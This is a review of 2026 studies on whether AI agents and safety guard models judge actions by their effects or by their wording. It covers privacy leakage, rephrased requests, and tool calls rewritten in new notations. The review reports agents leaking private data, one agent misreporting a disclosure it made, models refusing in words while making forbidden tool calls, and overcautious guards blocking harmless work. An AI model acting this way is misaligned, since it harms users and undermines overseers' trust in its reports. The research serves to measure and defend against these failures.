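But an agent that cared only about effects would also treat these types differently. A stolen card number can cost its owner money within minutes, whereas few people suffer much when a colleague learns their taste in hotels. Preferences and bookings are also often relevant to a task, while a social security number is hardly ever useful in a status report. An agent that considered only what would help the recipient would therefore produce much the same table, without regard to labels or privacy.

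Some of the 84.7% may not be real violations. Guo and colleagues protected an item only if a language model objected to disclosing it under each of three attitudes to privacy, ranging from strict to relaxed. A human annotator checked a sample and agreed with 94.3% of the protected items. The disagreements included personal preferences that the annotator thought hotel staff could properly receive because they would help the staff look after the guest, a reason unlikely to apply to the guest's social security number.

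The choice of tasks could also have widened the gap. The researchers kept a task only if another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something in it. Tasks contain about three protected items on average. If that agent usually leaked preferences, then most of the preferences in the benchmark had already proved easy to leak, while many of the card numbers were included only because they were in the same tasks.

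It is therefore plausible that agents withhold information because they recognise its label, but the breakdown can't establish this. A direct test would hold the recipient, the task and the potential harm constant and change only how recognisable the information is. For instance, researchers could put the same account number in a message with and without the words "account number". They could also keep the label and change the recipient. Results from CI-Work and MPCI-Bench suggest that agents would respond to the change of recipient, though not nearly enough.

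### The Singapore and Korea joint test

Government researchers found a similar division with tasks they had designed by hand. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes. The institutes gave three unnamed models 12 ordinary tasks, such as preparing new employees' first day, answering a customer about a late delivery and writing a public help page. There was no attacker. Each institute built its own test system and ran every task ten times with each model.

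The models met between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, because each run had to meet many criteria at once. The test system affected these results too. On Singapore's six tasks, the best model was fully correct and fully safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's.

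Agents generally recognised passwords and programming keys as sensitive and handled them well. They had more trouble when sensitivity depended on context. For example, they included customers' details in public posts compiled from internal records. In the delivery task, where a pushy customer asked about the shop's supplier, two of the three models met all the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, but none of those two models' runs was fully safe.

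In a technical-support task, agents included a customer's private access tokens in an email to a support engineer. Access tokens are among the most recognisable kinds of secret, so this failure doesn't fit the idea that agents simply withhold whatever looks like a secret. The agents may have been less careful because the engineer was a colleague, which would mean they considered the recipient and drew the wrong conclusion.

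Another case resembles the gap in PrivacyLens. A customer wanted a refund, and the company's records marked the customer as a critical risk. The agent correctly reasoned that it must not reveal this and should pass the case to a supervisor. It then sent the customer a message that disclosed the risk level and watchlist status and mentioned concerns about past refunds. Afterwards it recorded that it had informed the customer without revealing the flags.

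Baek and colleagues describe this as a failure to act on awareness. The leaked passage reads like a note meant for the supervisor, so the agent may have known what each person was allowed to see but lost track of whom it was addressing. Either way, its account of the message was wrong, and a guard that relied on that account would have approved the disclosure.

### What difficult scenarios leave out

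Both studies selected for scenarios in which agents leak information, so 67.9% and 94.4% do not estimate how likely an agent is to leak something in ordinary use. Goel and Gurevych found their scenarios with a search program that tested variations on three open-weight models. It rewarded scenarios in which the models completed the task and also disclosed something serious, and it discarded scenarios that scored too low. Guo and colleagues discarded every task on which their trial agent did not leak private information.

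A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an office gives an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are difficult and 950 are easy. If agents leak in 60% of the difficult tasks and 1% of the easy ones, the agent would leak in about 40 tasks, or 4%. Suppose a researcher then keeps only those 40 tasks and tests a second agent of equal quality on them. About 30 of them are difficult, so the second agent will leak in about 18. Its published leakage rate would be roughly 46%, although it would leak in only about 4% of the office's tasks, the same as the first agent.

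Goel and Gurevych acknowledge this and advise readers to compare agents rather than take the rates at face value. Comparisons are safer because every agent faces the same tasks, but selection could still distort them by penalising agents that share the trial models' weaknesses. There is little sign of that so far. In AgentCIBench, agents from model families not used in the search leaked about as often as the whole group. In AgentCIScope, GPT-6 Astra had one of the lower leakage rates even though the trial agent used an earlier model from the same developer.

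Selected scenarios also can't show which leaks are most common in practice. If people constantly mention their preferences but rarely keep social security numbers where an agent can find them, preferences would leak far more often even if agents protected both equally well. It is just as hard to predict from these scenarios how much a privacy prompt would help in practice. A prompt can't cut leakage by 35 percentage points where the rate is 4%. In ordinary work, where most messages contain nothing to hide, its main effect might be to make agents leave out information people wanted.

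CI-Work and the joint test deliberately expose agents to sensitive information, although neither selected tasks by whether agents failed them. To estimate how often agents disclose such information in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of real tasks and someone to read what the agents had disclosed. Few companies could do this without creating another privacy problem.

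## Experiments that reword the request to an agent

Guo and colleagues published rates only for their rewritten tasks, but some researchers have run several versions of a request with the same tools and setting, so the results can be compared. The most direct experiment would change only the verb in a request to disclose something. An agent might have to state a salary in one run and copy out the email that contains it in another, for the same requester and with the same permissions. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have instead swapped single words in requests to chatbots, added phrases that express urgency or rank, removed parts of a request, and moved the same fact from one place to another.

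### Synonyms and hints

Changing one word can change a chatbot's answer. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, collected harmless requests that models refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. As a control, they replaced a word that they expected to make no difference, and refusals changed by at most 2 points, so editing alone didn't cause the drop.

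The researchers used a model's internal activity to pick the word that pushed it hardest towards refusing, so replacing a typical word with a synonym would probably have less effect. The models were also fairly small, and none had tools. Similar swaps also made the models answer harmful requests more often, so their sensitivity to wording can lead them to answer harmful requests as well as refuse harmless ones.

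In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated word associated with harm to the end of 130 prompts, and every model's refusal rate rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret because an extra word can change what a request seems to ask for. In a related test on one model, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of the request.

Agents react to wording even in harmless requests. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, had a language model rewrite such requests to email assistants in different styles, and had another model reject any version that asked for something different. They then ran GPT-5.6 Terra on two sets of office tasks, ToolTalk and WorkBench. The table shows how much its success rate changed from the original requests to the rewritten ones.

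| Style of request | ToolTalk (originally 52.7%) | WorkBench (originally 90.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and direct | −2.0 points | −2.6 points |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Indirect | −22.4 | −10.7 |

With the indirect and formal requests, the agent mostly left out actions it should have taken and rarely took wrong ones. Some of the omissions after indirect requests may have been proper restraint, because an indirect request in this study might only mention a need or hint at one, and Anthropic tells its guard that a question such as "can we fix this?" is not an instruction. Restraint doesn't justify the omissions after formal requests, which ask for the same thing as explicitly as casual ones.

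These results make safety experiments harder to interpret. If an agent takes fewer harmful actions when a harmful request changes style, it may have recognised the harm, or it may have done less work overall. To tell which, an experimenter also needs to test harmless requests in the same styles.

### Urgency and rank in Korean requests

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) included such requests. Its 52 pairs of tasks are adapted from AgentHarm, an established collection of harmful tasks for agents. In one pair, the harmful task is to send someone's private files out of a computer without permission, and the harmless one is to write a checklist for preventing such leaks.

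Kim wrote each task in six Korean forms. The neutral form contained only the request, and the other five put a fixed phrase in front of it. The phrase made the request polite, indirect or urgent, attributed it to a superior, or added a promise to take responsibility for the outcome. Korean suits this kind of experiment because speakers mark politeness and social rank in their grammar. Three versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model from 2025, attempted every request three times with simulated tools and three times without tools.

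Without tools, none of the models gave an unsafe answer to any form of any request. With tools, they sometimes broke the safety rules of the simulated workplace. These are the shares of runs on harmful tasks in which they did so:

| Form of request | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.0% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| Polite | 1.9% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Indirect | 1.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
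| From a superior | 1.9% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Urgent | 5.8% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| User takes responsibility | 0.6% | 4.5% | 6.4% |

Urgency produced the highest rate in all three models, but two features of the design make it hard to attribute this to urgent wording. In the harmful tasks, the information the agent received about its environment included a label naming the form of the request. A model could have reacted to the label instead of the phrase, and Kim acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate the two. The urgent phrase also changed the instructions along with the tone, because it told the agent to leave procedural checks until later. The phrase about a superior did the same by telling the agent to act without further confirmation.

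Kim addressed the second problem in a further experiment, which removed the instructions to skip checks and added neutral phrases of similar length for comparison. Runs with the urgent phrases were still unsafe more often, at 7.7% against 2.6% for the 8B model, 5.1% against 1.9% for the 14B and 8.3% against 6.4% for the 32B, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The experiment had little chance of finding a significant difference. Kim used a sign test, which looks only at the tasks where the two forms gave different results and asks how often a fair coin would produce such a lopsided split. With the 8B model, three of the 52 tasks differed, all in the expected direction, so

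p = 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25.

With only three tasks, the p-value could not have been lower. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, which takes at least six tasks that all change in the same direction (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). One comparison met this threshold. When the request came from someone in charge, the 14B model acted unsafely more often in six tasks and less often in none. But this was one of six comparisons, and Kim did not adjust for the number of tests. The controls therefore do not settle whether urgent wording alone makes these models less safe.

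The harmless tasks carried no label, so they give clearer evidence that the added phrases mattered. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them when the request was neutral and 94.2% when the user promised to take responsibility. The 32B model completed 29.5% when the request was urgent and 63.5% when it came from a superior.

Qwen3-8B broke no rules in the neutral form, but it also got very little done, which may be part of why it broke none. But inaction can't explain the whole pattern. With urgent wording, the 32B model completed the fewest harmless tasks and still broke the most rules. When the user took responsibility, the 8B model completed nearly all the harmless tasks but broke a rule in only one of 156 runs on harmful ones.

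### Topic, operation and detail

Kim's study added phrases to requests without changing the task. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy changed the task itself to find out which part of a harmful request an agent responds to. Each agent had one tool, which fetched a web page from an address given in the request. The researchers recorded whether the agent called the tool.

One experiment divided each of 147 harmful requests into three parts: a topic, such as a controlled substance; a requested operation, such as explaining how to produce it; and a phrase asking for specific detail. GPT-4o then replaced the topic or the operation with something neutral, or removed the request for detail. The combinations of these changes, including no change, gave eight versions of each request, a 2×2×2 design.

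Let A, B and C stand for the topic, the operation and the detail, with 1 for the original part and 0 for the neutral or missing one. If ρ(A, B, C) is the share of requests for which the agent calls the tool, the main effect of the operation is

β_B = ¼ · Σ [ρ(A, 1, C) − ρ(A, 0, C)],

where the sum runs over the four combinations of A and C. The formula compares the harmful operation with the neutral one four times, with everything else the same, and averages the differences. These are the averages for seven open-weight models:

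| Topic | Request for detail | Calls, neutral operation | Calls, harmful operation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Removed | 86.3% | 74.0% | −12.3 |
| Neutral | Kept | 83.3% | 70.6% | −12.7 |
| Harmful | Removed | 84.8% | 66.3% | −18.5 |
| Harmful | Kept | 81.6% | 48.8% | −32.8 |

The average difference is −19 points, so a harmful operation made the agents less likely to call the tool. The same calculation gives 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order when it reports these results, so they appear there as positive numbers.)

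The operation mattered about twice as much when the topic was harmful as when it was neutral. An agent that judged requests by their effects would show this pattern, because explaining how to produce something is harmful only if the product is. The drop of about 12 points with a neutral topic is harder to explain. The models may have reacted to the verb alone, or the remaining words may still have suggested something harmful.

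In a separate control, Nawal and colleagues kept the harmful topic and the web address but gave the request a protective or educational purpose. Six of the seven models then called the tool at least 99.7% of the time, so the agents were probably not just avoiding alarming topics.

The operation's effect varied widely between models. It reduced calls by 40.1 points in Llama 3.2 3B but by only 2.6 in Mistral Nemo, and it increased them by 6.1 points in Mistral 7B, which seldom called the tool for any version. In three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the reduction ranged from 22.8 to 51.0 points, and the operation again had a larger effect than the other two parts.

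These results don't show that the models were wrong to respond to the operation. Replacing a harmful operation with a neutral one changes what the user is asking for, so the right verdict may change too. The experiment therefore tests sensitivity, not invariance. It shows that agents respond to the requested operation, but not whether they respond to its meaning or to the words used for it. Nawal and colleagues accept this and suggest writing pairs of requests with smaller differences. Such pairs could include verbs with the same effect, which a good agent should treat alike.

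### Refusing in words while calling the tool

Experiments like these have to record what the agent does, because its written answer can be misleading. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, 33.6% of harmful calls came with a written refusal, with the share ranging from zero for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo. An experimenter who read only the text would have counted these calls as refusals.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already found the same split in six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated tools from fields such as medicine, finance and law, and defined the gap for a run x as

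GAP(x) = T-safe(x) ∧ ¬TC-safe(x).

T-safe means that the agent refuses the request in its final text and reveals none of the personal data planted in the test. TC-safe means that the agent attempts no forbidden tool call. The gap occurs when the agent gives a T-safe answer but attempts a forbidden call. In a third of the study's 17,420 runs, the system prompt included an instruction to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. The gap still occurred 219 times in those runs.

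The two studies measure slightly different things. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text that the agent wrote after its last tool call. An agent would therefore count towards the gap if it wrongly opened a patient's record, realised what it contained and declined to share it with the person who asked. Nawal and colleagues looked for a refusal in the same turn as the call, before the web page had come back, so their result can't be explained by agents changing their minds after seeing the page.

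A gap of zero doesn't make an agent safe either. An agent that carries out every harmful request without objecting never contradicts itself.

Kim's experiments also found a mismatch between what an agent said and what it did. In one run, Qwen3-8B replied that it could not perform the request, but its record showed that it had opened a restricted file without the required approval.

Teaching a model to refuse in words may sometimes restrain its actions as well. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on written refusals that involved no tools. In three models, harmful calls then fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, while the models still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. Results for the other four were unclear because some stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests or produced broken calls. The study is only a pilot, with one training run per model.

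Cartagena and Teixeira ran a program that blocked forbidden tool calls, but the models attempted as many of them as they did without it. The program did reduce leaks of personal data, because blocked calls returned nothing and it removed personal data from the results of other calls.

### A warning or a plain statement of fact

The wording of a document can also influence an agent that reads it. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted information about a lawsuit in files that agents had to work with. One version was an emphatic warning not to use the file. The other only stated facts about the lawsuit, including that the file was under a litigation hold, a measure that keeps evidence from being lost. In the test, the correct decision for both versions was to leave the task undone.

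| Model | Stopped after a warning | Stopped after plain facts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

These percentages come from only seven tasks (GPT-5.4 attempted each three times), and the difference was statistically significant only for DeepSeek. It did not reliably recur when Xiao repeated the comparison with seven publishing tasks. On those tasks, DeepSeek stopped equally often in both versions, GPT-5.4 stopped more often after the warning, and Gemini stopped slightly less often.

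The two versions also gave the agent different amounts of help. The warning told it what not to do, but with the facts it had to work out that a litigation hold was a reason not to distribute the file. That isn't obvious, because a hold is mainly a duty to preserve documents, and Xiao presents the rule as an assumption of the test, not as a statement of law. When given the facts, DeepSeek may have lacked the legal knowledge or the instruction, as well as the alarming words.

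Agents that operate a phone were also slightly more likely to comply with a harmful request when the user didn't state its harmful purpose. In *Alignment Is Local*, An, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that this raised compliance by 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points in three models with a safety instruction.

### The same fact on screen and in the instruction

In *SEAM*, a larger study, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) kept the sentence the same and changed where the agent read it. They built 600 computer tasks in which an ordinary request would harm someone. In one, a colleague emails to ask for a spa session for a client, Mei Lin. The booking page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another page shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page looks alarming, and nobody is trying to deceive the agent, but it has to put the two facts together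 before it confirms the booking.

Three more versions of each task add one sentence stating the conflict. The sentence appears in the colleague's email, in the user's instruction as a quotation from the colleague, or in the instruction as the user's own remark. The table shows how often DeepSeek V4.1 Flash confirmed the harmful booking, or took the equivalent action in other tasks.

| Where the agent could read about the conflict | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
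|---|---|---|
| Two separate pages | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| Colleague's email | 58.3% | 16.4% |
| User's instruction, quoting the colleague | 14.4% | 1.9% |
| User's instruction, in the user's own voice | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Moving the sentence from the email to the instruction reduced harmful actions much more than changing who said it. Without reasoning, moving the sentence reduced them by about 44 points, and changing the speaker reduced them by about 7. A later build of the same model showed the same pattern.

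The booking has the same effect on Mei Lin in all four versions, so an agent that judged actions by their effects should refuse every time. But changing the position of the sentence changes more than the wording. Zhou and colleagues point out that a user who repeats a colleague's warning may be signalling concern about it. The agent also received the instruction as text but saw the email only in a screenshot. Training against prompt injection might also make agents discount the facts in emails as well as the instructions in them.

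The agents usually recognised the harm when asked. Zhou and colleagues showed some of the models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With reasoning turned on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. When the models acted on the tasks themselves, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had answered "stop" to most of those. PrivacyLens found a similar gap between models' answers about a disclosure and what they disclose.

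The problem extends beyond safety. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced a health or safety limit with a spending limit or a similar rule. DeepSeek with reasoning broke these rules in 92.6% of runs when they appeared only on screen, compared with 52.6% for the matching safety limits. It evidently had trouble applying any fact from an earlier page, but did somewhat better when someone could get hurt.

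Some current agents largely avoid these harms. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful tasks and completed 78.4% of the harmless versions, such as a session in cooler water. GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest reasoning setting carried out 3.6% of the harmful tasks and completed 83.6% of the harmless ones. The open-weight and lower-cost models completed more of the harmless tasks but caused far more harm. When Claude failed a harmless task, it had usually stopped without confirming the booking, so part of its advantage came from being more cautious in general.

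### How people react to euphemism

People's judgements also depend on wording. In *Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021), 1,906 US residents rated actions described in either agreeable or disagreeable terms. In one example, a woman called Emily worked at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse" (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021, *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*). Participants judged actions more favourably when they read the agreeable term. They also considered both descriptions largely truthful, so they had little reason to correct for the speaker's choice of words.

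The effect extends to clear wrongdoing. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) found that euphemisms made bribery and fraud seem less serious, across studies with 3,081 participants in total.

These experiments share a weakness with those on agents, because a euphemism can change the meaning as well as the tone. Someone who reads "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture" may imagine milder treatment. Walker and colleagues tested this in their fourth study by giving some participants factual details of the event. Walker (2023) reports that the choice of term still influenced these participants, but less, in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, a dissertation that covers eight such experiments. The ambiguity of the terms therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

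The human results suggest that sensitivity to wording is not unique to language models. A person who approves an agent's actions from a short description may also be influenced by how it is worded. The sizes of the effects in people and agents can't be compared, however, because Walker's participants rated the actions of fictional people, while the agents had to decide whether to act. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same requests, tools and records, and count what each disclosed.

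## Experiments that rewrite the same tool call for a guard

Rewording a request often changes what the user is asking for, as happened with Kim's urgent phrases, which included an instruction to put off checks. A tool call is easier to rewrite without changing its meaning, because it has only a tool name and some arguments, and a program can check that both stay the same when the notation changes. In *ToolRosetta*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether guards give the same verdict on a call when it is written in different notations. This is the cleanest test so far of whether a verdict depends on the action or its wording.

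Developers mostly train and test guards on calls in JSON, a format that lists each argument next to its name. But programming agents do much of their work through one or two general tools that run Python code or shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). A guard for such an agent has to find the action inside a string of code.

### One call in four notations

Suppose an agent wants to book a meeting room for two hours. A guard could receive the call in any of these forms:

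| Notation | Tool | What the agent gives the tool |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | `book_room` | `{"room": "B12", "hours": 2}` |
| Python | `execute_python` | `book_room(room='B12', hours=2)` |
| Shell | `execute_bash` | `book_room --room B12 --hours 2` |
| Prose | none named | "I will now book room B12 for 2 hours." |

The researchers' program could rewrite 6,764 calls in Python and shell. When it converted the rewritten calls back, all of them matched the originals. The user's request and the earlier steps stayed the same, so each rewritten call could keep its original label of safe or unsafe.

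The prose versions, which Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote, are less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the exact call from 1,745 of 1,921 sentences. Another language model then reviewed the 185 sentences that a checking model had failed on, and rejected only one.

The labels come from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which recorded agents at work and labelled each proposed call as safe, controversial or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted controversial calls as unsafe. Their main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads while it handles email, banking or travel. Another 718 steps, 512 of them unsafe, came from AgentHarm, where the user asks for something harmful.

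### What the placebos remove

The two baselines described earlier, an added space and a longer tool list, serve as placebos. As in Weng and colleagues' study, the excess flip rate is the flip rate minus the baseline's.

As controls, Demirkiran and Ernstberger used the tool-list placebo for the Python and shell rewrites and the added space for their other changes. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained on JSON calls, changed 19.4% of its AgentDojo verdicts when the calls were rewritten in shell form. About 3.8% changed when only the tool list grew, which leaves 15.6 points attributable to the rewriting. With Llama 4 Maverick, the longer list alone raised the share of unsafe AgentDojo steps caught by 3.7 points.

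The placebos don't fully isolate the effect of notation. The tool-list placebo mentions a code-running tool but never calls it, whereas the shell version calls one. A guard might reasonably be warier of a command line than of a booking tool, because a command line can do almost anything. Passing the original JSON through the shell tool would help to separate this wariness from the effect of notation. The researchers also ran none of the commands, but stipulated that a shell command such as `book_room` would do exactly what the tool of that name does.

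### Which guards changed their verdicts

The results cover eleven guards but only ten models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash appears a second time without the user's request. Five of the models are small specialised guards for agents, and the others are general-purpose models with instructions to act as guards. These are the results for AgentDojo, with changes in percentage points:

| Guard | Harmless steps blocked, JSON | Change in Python | Change in shell | Change in unsafe steps blocked, shell |
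|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
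| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked 21 to 47 percentage points more of the harmless actions when they were written as shell commands. AgentDoG blocked about 93% of them. Safiron went from blocking few harmful or harmless actions to blocking about two thirds of both, so its verdicts barely distinguished one kind from the other.

The two frontier models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were much steadier. Across both collections, neither model's error rates moved by more than 3.4 percentage points. The largest change was Gemini's on AgentHarm, about seven of 206 harmless steps. The open-weight general models were also fairly steady, but less accurate to begin with. Qwen 3.8 27B blocked about a third of the harmless AgentDojo steps in every notation.

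The shell form let few additional harmful actions through. TS-Guard and Safiron each missed only three unsafe AgentDojo steps that they had caught in JSON, and AgentDoG and ShieldAgent missed none. The main harm would be to users, whose ordinary work the guard would interrupt. However, the researchers wrote each notation in one plain style and did not try to disguise anything, though an attacker might.

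Three of the guards whose results changed when the call was reworded were built to judge more than a single call. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a guard that judges the whole record of an agent's work, and ShieldAgent and Safiron also judge whole records or plans. The experiments show that these three are unstable when checking single calls, but don't measure how well they do their usual work. Only TS-Guard and StepGuard were built to check one call at a time, and of these two, only TS-Guard's results changed.

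Rewriting the calls as prose had the smallest effect. Among the guards that accept free text, excess flips never exceeded 3 points, and TS-Guard blocked harmless AgentDojo steps at the same rate as before. Unfamiliar notation therefore can't fully explain TS-Guard's trouble with shell commands, since its training on JSON calls didn't obviously prepare it for prose either.

### How TS-Guard's accuracy fell

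TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 harmless AgentDojo steps in shell form. It also allowed about 12 that it had previously blocked, so the net increase was 184. The published rates correspond to these counts:

| | JSON | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless steps blocked, of 868 | 68 (7.8%) | 252 (29.0%) |
| Unsafe steps blocked, of 352 | 311 (88.4%) | 334 (94.9%) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe steps a guard blocks and the share of harmless steps it allows:

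JSON: ½ × (311/352 + 800/868) = 0.903

Shell: ½ × (334/352 + 616/868) = 0.829

The figures don't establish Demirkiran and Ernstberger's conclusion that TS-Guard became worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones, rather than just more cautious. If a guard blocks every action whose estimated risk exceeds some threshold, lowering the threshold could make it catch a few more unsafe actions and block many more harmless ones, as TS-Guard did. A developer could correct excess caution by raising the threshold, but would have to retrain a guard that had become worse at telling safe steps from unsafe ones. Data on TS-Guard's confidence in each verdict would help settle which change occurred.

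Part of TS-Guard's training data came from a collection called ASB. Even so, when other ASB steps were rewritten as shell commands, the share of harmless steps it blocked rose by 37.8 percentage points, while the share of unsafe steps it caught rose by only 1.5. On AgentHarm, the change of notation moved TS-Guard from fifth to last in a ranking of eight guards, so a company that chose a guard for a programming agent by its score on JSON calls could choose badly.

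### Removing the agent's reasoning

In the original steps, the agent briefly explains what it is about to do. In another version of the test, Demirkiran and Ernstberger deleted this explanation and left the call in JSON.

Without the agent's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked harmless AgentDojo steps at a rate 3.2 points lower and caught about as many unsafe ones. The researchers note that the agent's reasoning in AgentDojo echoes the attacker's planted instruction, which may have led Claude to block harmless actions. Removing the reasoning raised the block rate on harmless steps for other guards, by 11.9 points for AgentDoG, 5.0 for Nemotron and 3.6 for Llama, so the reasoning had apparently made them more likely to allow those steps.

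The researchers also withheld the user's request from Gemini to find out where a guard gets its information about an action's purpose. On AgentHarm, removing the agent's reasoning as well reduced the share of unsafe steps that Gemini caught by 4.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4). When Gemini had the request, removing the reasoning did not reduce this share. Gemini seems to substitute the agent's reasoning for a missing request.

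The paper's summary makes a stronger claim, that the agent's reasoning "is where intent is read from". That is too strong for a result that appeared in only one model, and only when the request was left out. Anthropic's guard for Claude Code receives the user's messages but not the agent's explanations, and Gemini performed no worse under a similar arrangement. The results for AgentDoG suggest that a weaker guard might block more harmless work.

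### Converting the call back to JSON

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's remedy is a parser of about forty lines of code that turns the Python or shell version back into JSON before it reaches the guard. For the calls in their test, this necessarily removes the whole effect, because the guard receives its original input again. A developer whose agent wraps simple calls in code could add such a parser with little work.

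The researchers describe the parser as a practical version of Li and Zhao's position, which they summarise as "judge the effect, not the string". But the parser only replaces one string with another that the guard handles better. If a call forwards an email by its identifier, neither the JSON version nor the shell version shows the salary in that email. The parser also can't give the guard information about what the user has authorised, which is Li and Zhao's main concern.

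Real-world code is harder to convert. An agent might write a short program that reads addresses from a file and sends a message to each one. The program's text doesn't contain the addresses, so no parser could recover the recipients from it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their parser doesn't defend against arbitrary code.

### Why StepGuard held steady

General-purpose models may cope better with code because they handle structured data well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, found evidence that this skill matters for guards. They used a program to insert one fault, such as a leaked password or a tool that didn't exist, into each record of an agent completing a harmless task. They tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 of these records. Performance had a correlation of about 0.8 with scores on a test of describing structured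 data accurately, but only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules.

This is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the notation. Several of the inserted faults were themselves structural, such as an invented tool name or an unnecessary argument, so even a guard that could judge harm would need skill with structured data to find them. The advantage that Chen and colleagues report for general-purpose models also depends on how the question is asked. When guards had a list of the risks and answered only "safe" or "unsafe", the best general-purpose model reached a balanced accuracy of 62.8% and the best specialised guard 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

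Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *UniGuard* that guards trained on one kind of input, such as chat prompts, often fail on another, such as the record of an agent's work, though these inputs also differ in the evidence they contain.

StepGuard is a small specialised guard, so its stability needs some other explanation. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained it on safe and unsafe actions that branch from the same context, which could have taught it to look at what each action does. Its input format doesn't explain the difference. StepGuard receives a parsed record, with the tool and its arguments in separate fields, instead of the agent's full text, but AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron receive parsed records too, and their judgements still changed. Size doesn't explain it either, because AgentDoG also has 4 billion parameters.

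StepGuard's training data and instructions may matter more. The training data covered 15 sensitive tools, including a shell tool, and paired each unsafe use of these tools with an authorised one. That would make StepGuard less likely to treat a shell command as a warning sign. StepGuard is also instructed to consider what would happen if the action ran, and told that sensitive tools are not automatically unsafe.

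StepGuard was also the most accurate of the five specialised guards on the original AgentDojo steps. Ranking the five by accuracy in JSON gives the same order as ranking them by stability in shell form, from StepGuard down to Safiron. But accuracy can't fully explain stability, because Qwen, Llama and Nemotron were all less accurate than TS-Guard on these steps yet much more stable.

StepGuard's verdicts also depended somewhat on notation. Its excess flips in shell form were 1.1 points on AgentDojo and 3.6 on AgentHarm, though the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. In Zheng and colleagues' own tests, 134 of its 307 false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools, so it still sometimes treats the choice of tool as a sign of danger.

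Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five specialised guards are too few to identify the property that kept StepGuard steady. Giving TS-Guard the same instructions would test one possibility, and retraining StepGuard without the shell examples would test another.

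## Training experiments: can a model learn to ignore the wording?

StepGuard's verdicts barely changed when a call was written in a different notation, although its developers had not aimed for that in training. Other researchers have deliberately tried to train this consistency, mostly in chatbots that answer questions. Their methods differ mainly in where the right answer comes from, which can be the model itself, the design of the training data, or people.

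### Copying the answer to the plain prompt

Consistency training uses pairs of prompts. The clean prompt contains only the request. The wrapped prompt adds text that should make no difference, such as a role-play story or a remark about which answer the user prefers. The most common version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from Chua and colleagues (2024) and has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, and the developer saves the answer.
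2. The developer pairs the saved answer with the wrapped prompt.
3. Training adjusts the model until it gives the saved answer to the wrapped prompt.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(y | x),

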